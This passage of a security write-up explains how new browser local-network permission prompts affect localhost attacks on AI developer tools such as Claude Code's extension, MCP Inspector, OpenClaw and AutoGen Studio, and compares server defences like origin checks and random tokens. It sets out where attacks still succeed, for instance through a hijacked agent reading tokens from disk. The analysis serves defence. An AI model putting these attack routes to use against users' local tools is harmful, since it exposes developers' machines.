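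Visualware, a maker of network-testing software that the change affected, says Chrome 142 introduced the restriction in October 2025 and Chrome 147 extended it to WebSockets in April 2026. Between those releases, Chrome would have asked the user before a page sent the MCP Inspector an HTTP request, but not before a page opened a WebSocket to OpenClaw, which was still vulnerable in February 2026. Edge, Brave and Opera use the same underlying code and have the same restriction.

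Chrome's developers delayed the WebSocket part several times while they discussed it with affected companies. They approved it in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) discussion, where an engineer puts the usage of WebSockets to local addresses at roughly 0.1% and says that websites' fraud checks probably inflate the figure. Few legitimate sites will therefore trigger the question.

Firefox followed a few months later. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), Firefox began requiring permission with version 151, and Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) say that version 153, of 21 July, turned the restriction on for everyone. The restriction did not yet cover WebSockets. The developer responsible for them, smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, moved that change to version 154 to give it a full cycle of test builds. MDN's *Firefox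 154 release notes for developers* (2026) give 18 August as its release date.

Mozilla had its own reason to act. *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the summary of a FOSDEM talk about Firefox's version, cites the discovery in June 2025 that scripts from Meta and Yandex had used localhost to track millions of Android users across the web.

Safari appears to have no equivalent yet. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, has had a ticket for the feature, *Implement Local Network Access* (Reno, 2023), open since 2023. Work on the check was under way in July 2026, when *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026) noted that there was no permission prompt. QZ, whose printing software also relies on localhost connections, points out that Apple restricts local network access in the operating system. However, that restriction covers other devices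 on the network, not programs on the same Mac.

### What this changes for the 2025 attack

In a current version of Chrome or Firefox, the attack on Claude Code's extension would stall at the port search. The browser would show a permission prompt when the script first tried to reach localhost, and if the user refused, the script could not find the extension.

Some attacks would fail before the browser asked the user for permission. According to MDN, only pages loaded over an encrypted connection can request it. Advertisements often load in a frame, a web page inside another. A frame from a different site cannot use the permission unless the surrounding page passes it on, so a malicious advertisement in a frame would usually fail too.

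If the user clicks Allow, the attack works as it did in 2025. The permission covers all loopback addresses and ports, so one click would let the script search the whole port range. The user might well click Allow if the attacker had broken into a site they trusted. If that site already had permission, perhaps for printing, the browser might not ask again. Companies can grant the permission to chosen sites in advance, which spares employees the prompt but makes a break-in at one of those sites more useful to an attacker.

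Browsers that lack the feature don't ask the user for permission. They may still refuse an unencrypted connection to localhost from an encrypted page, but an attacker can try to avoid that by serving the page unencrypted. Another gap is Android's WebView, which apps use to display web pages. WebView grants the permission unconditionally, according to Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing*. This makes little difference to Claude Code's extension, which runs in desktop editors.

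The permission also doesn't restrict programs that connect without a browser. An agent that runs a script can connect to localhost as freely as the Claude Code CLI can. It is less clear whether the permission would have stopped AutoJack, which did involve a browser. It might have blocked a page from a public site, but nobody is watching a headless browser to answer the prompt, so the result would probably depend on how the developer had set it up. A page served from localhost would not have needed permission.

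### Which defences would have stopped each attack

Servers can protect themselves regardless of the user's browser. The table shows whether each defence alone would have stopped a malicious web page.

| Defence | Claude Code extension | MCP Inspector | OpenClaw | AutoGen Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: it had one |
| Random token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
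| Rate limit | No | No | Yes, unless the password was very weak | No |
| Channel that browsers cannot reach | Yes | Yes, but impractical | Yes, but it would cut off the web dashboard | Yes, but impractical |

A random token is the most dependable of these defenses for a server that has to accept connections. It would have stopped the page in all four cases, and it also keeps out other computers on the network, which can forge an Origin header. OpenClaw's password was also a secret, but people choose passwords that others can guess. A rate limit makes up for some of that weakness, but it would have added almost nothing to a 128-bit token and could not have helped the other three servers, which had no secret to guess.

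How the client sends the secret also matters. Claude Code's token goes in a header that a web page cannot set, whereas OpenClaw's gateway must have accepted the password in a form that a page could send, perhaps as a message over the open connection.

A token offers less protection when the attacker works through an agent that can run code, because the agent may be able to read the token from the disk. Microsoft recommends running a browsing agent under a separate account or in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. It also recommends letting the server start only programs on a fixed list. This restriction would have limited the damage in AutoGen Studio and the MCP Inspector even after an attacker had connected.

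Standard input and output avoids the problem because it uses no port. The MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio both used it to communicate with MCP servers, but they were vulnerable before that communication began. Each let a web interface specify which program to start, and a web interface needs an endpoint that a browser can reach.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents a design that combines several of these defences. The app server connects OpenAI's Codex coding agent to other programs, including its VS Code extension, and uses standard input and output by default. Developers can choose a WebSocket instead, which OpenAI describes as experimental and unsupported, and can protect it in three ways:

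- The server reads a secret token from a file, and the client must present the same token.
- The server stores only a hash of the token, a fingerprint that can verify the token but does not reveal it.
- The client presents a token signed with a secret that the server also knows. The server can also check who issued the token and whom it was meant for.

In each case, the client sends the token in a header while opening the connection, and the server checks it before accepting any commands. The part of the server that answers health checks also rejects HTTP requests with an Origin header, as the Claude Code extension could have done in 2025. But the token is optional. OpenAI warns that during the rollout, a WebSocket open to other computers accepts clients without a token by default, and it tells developers to set up authentication before opening one to other computers.
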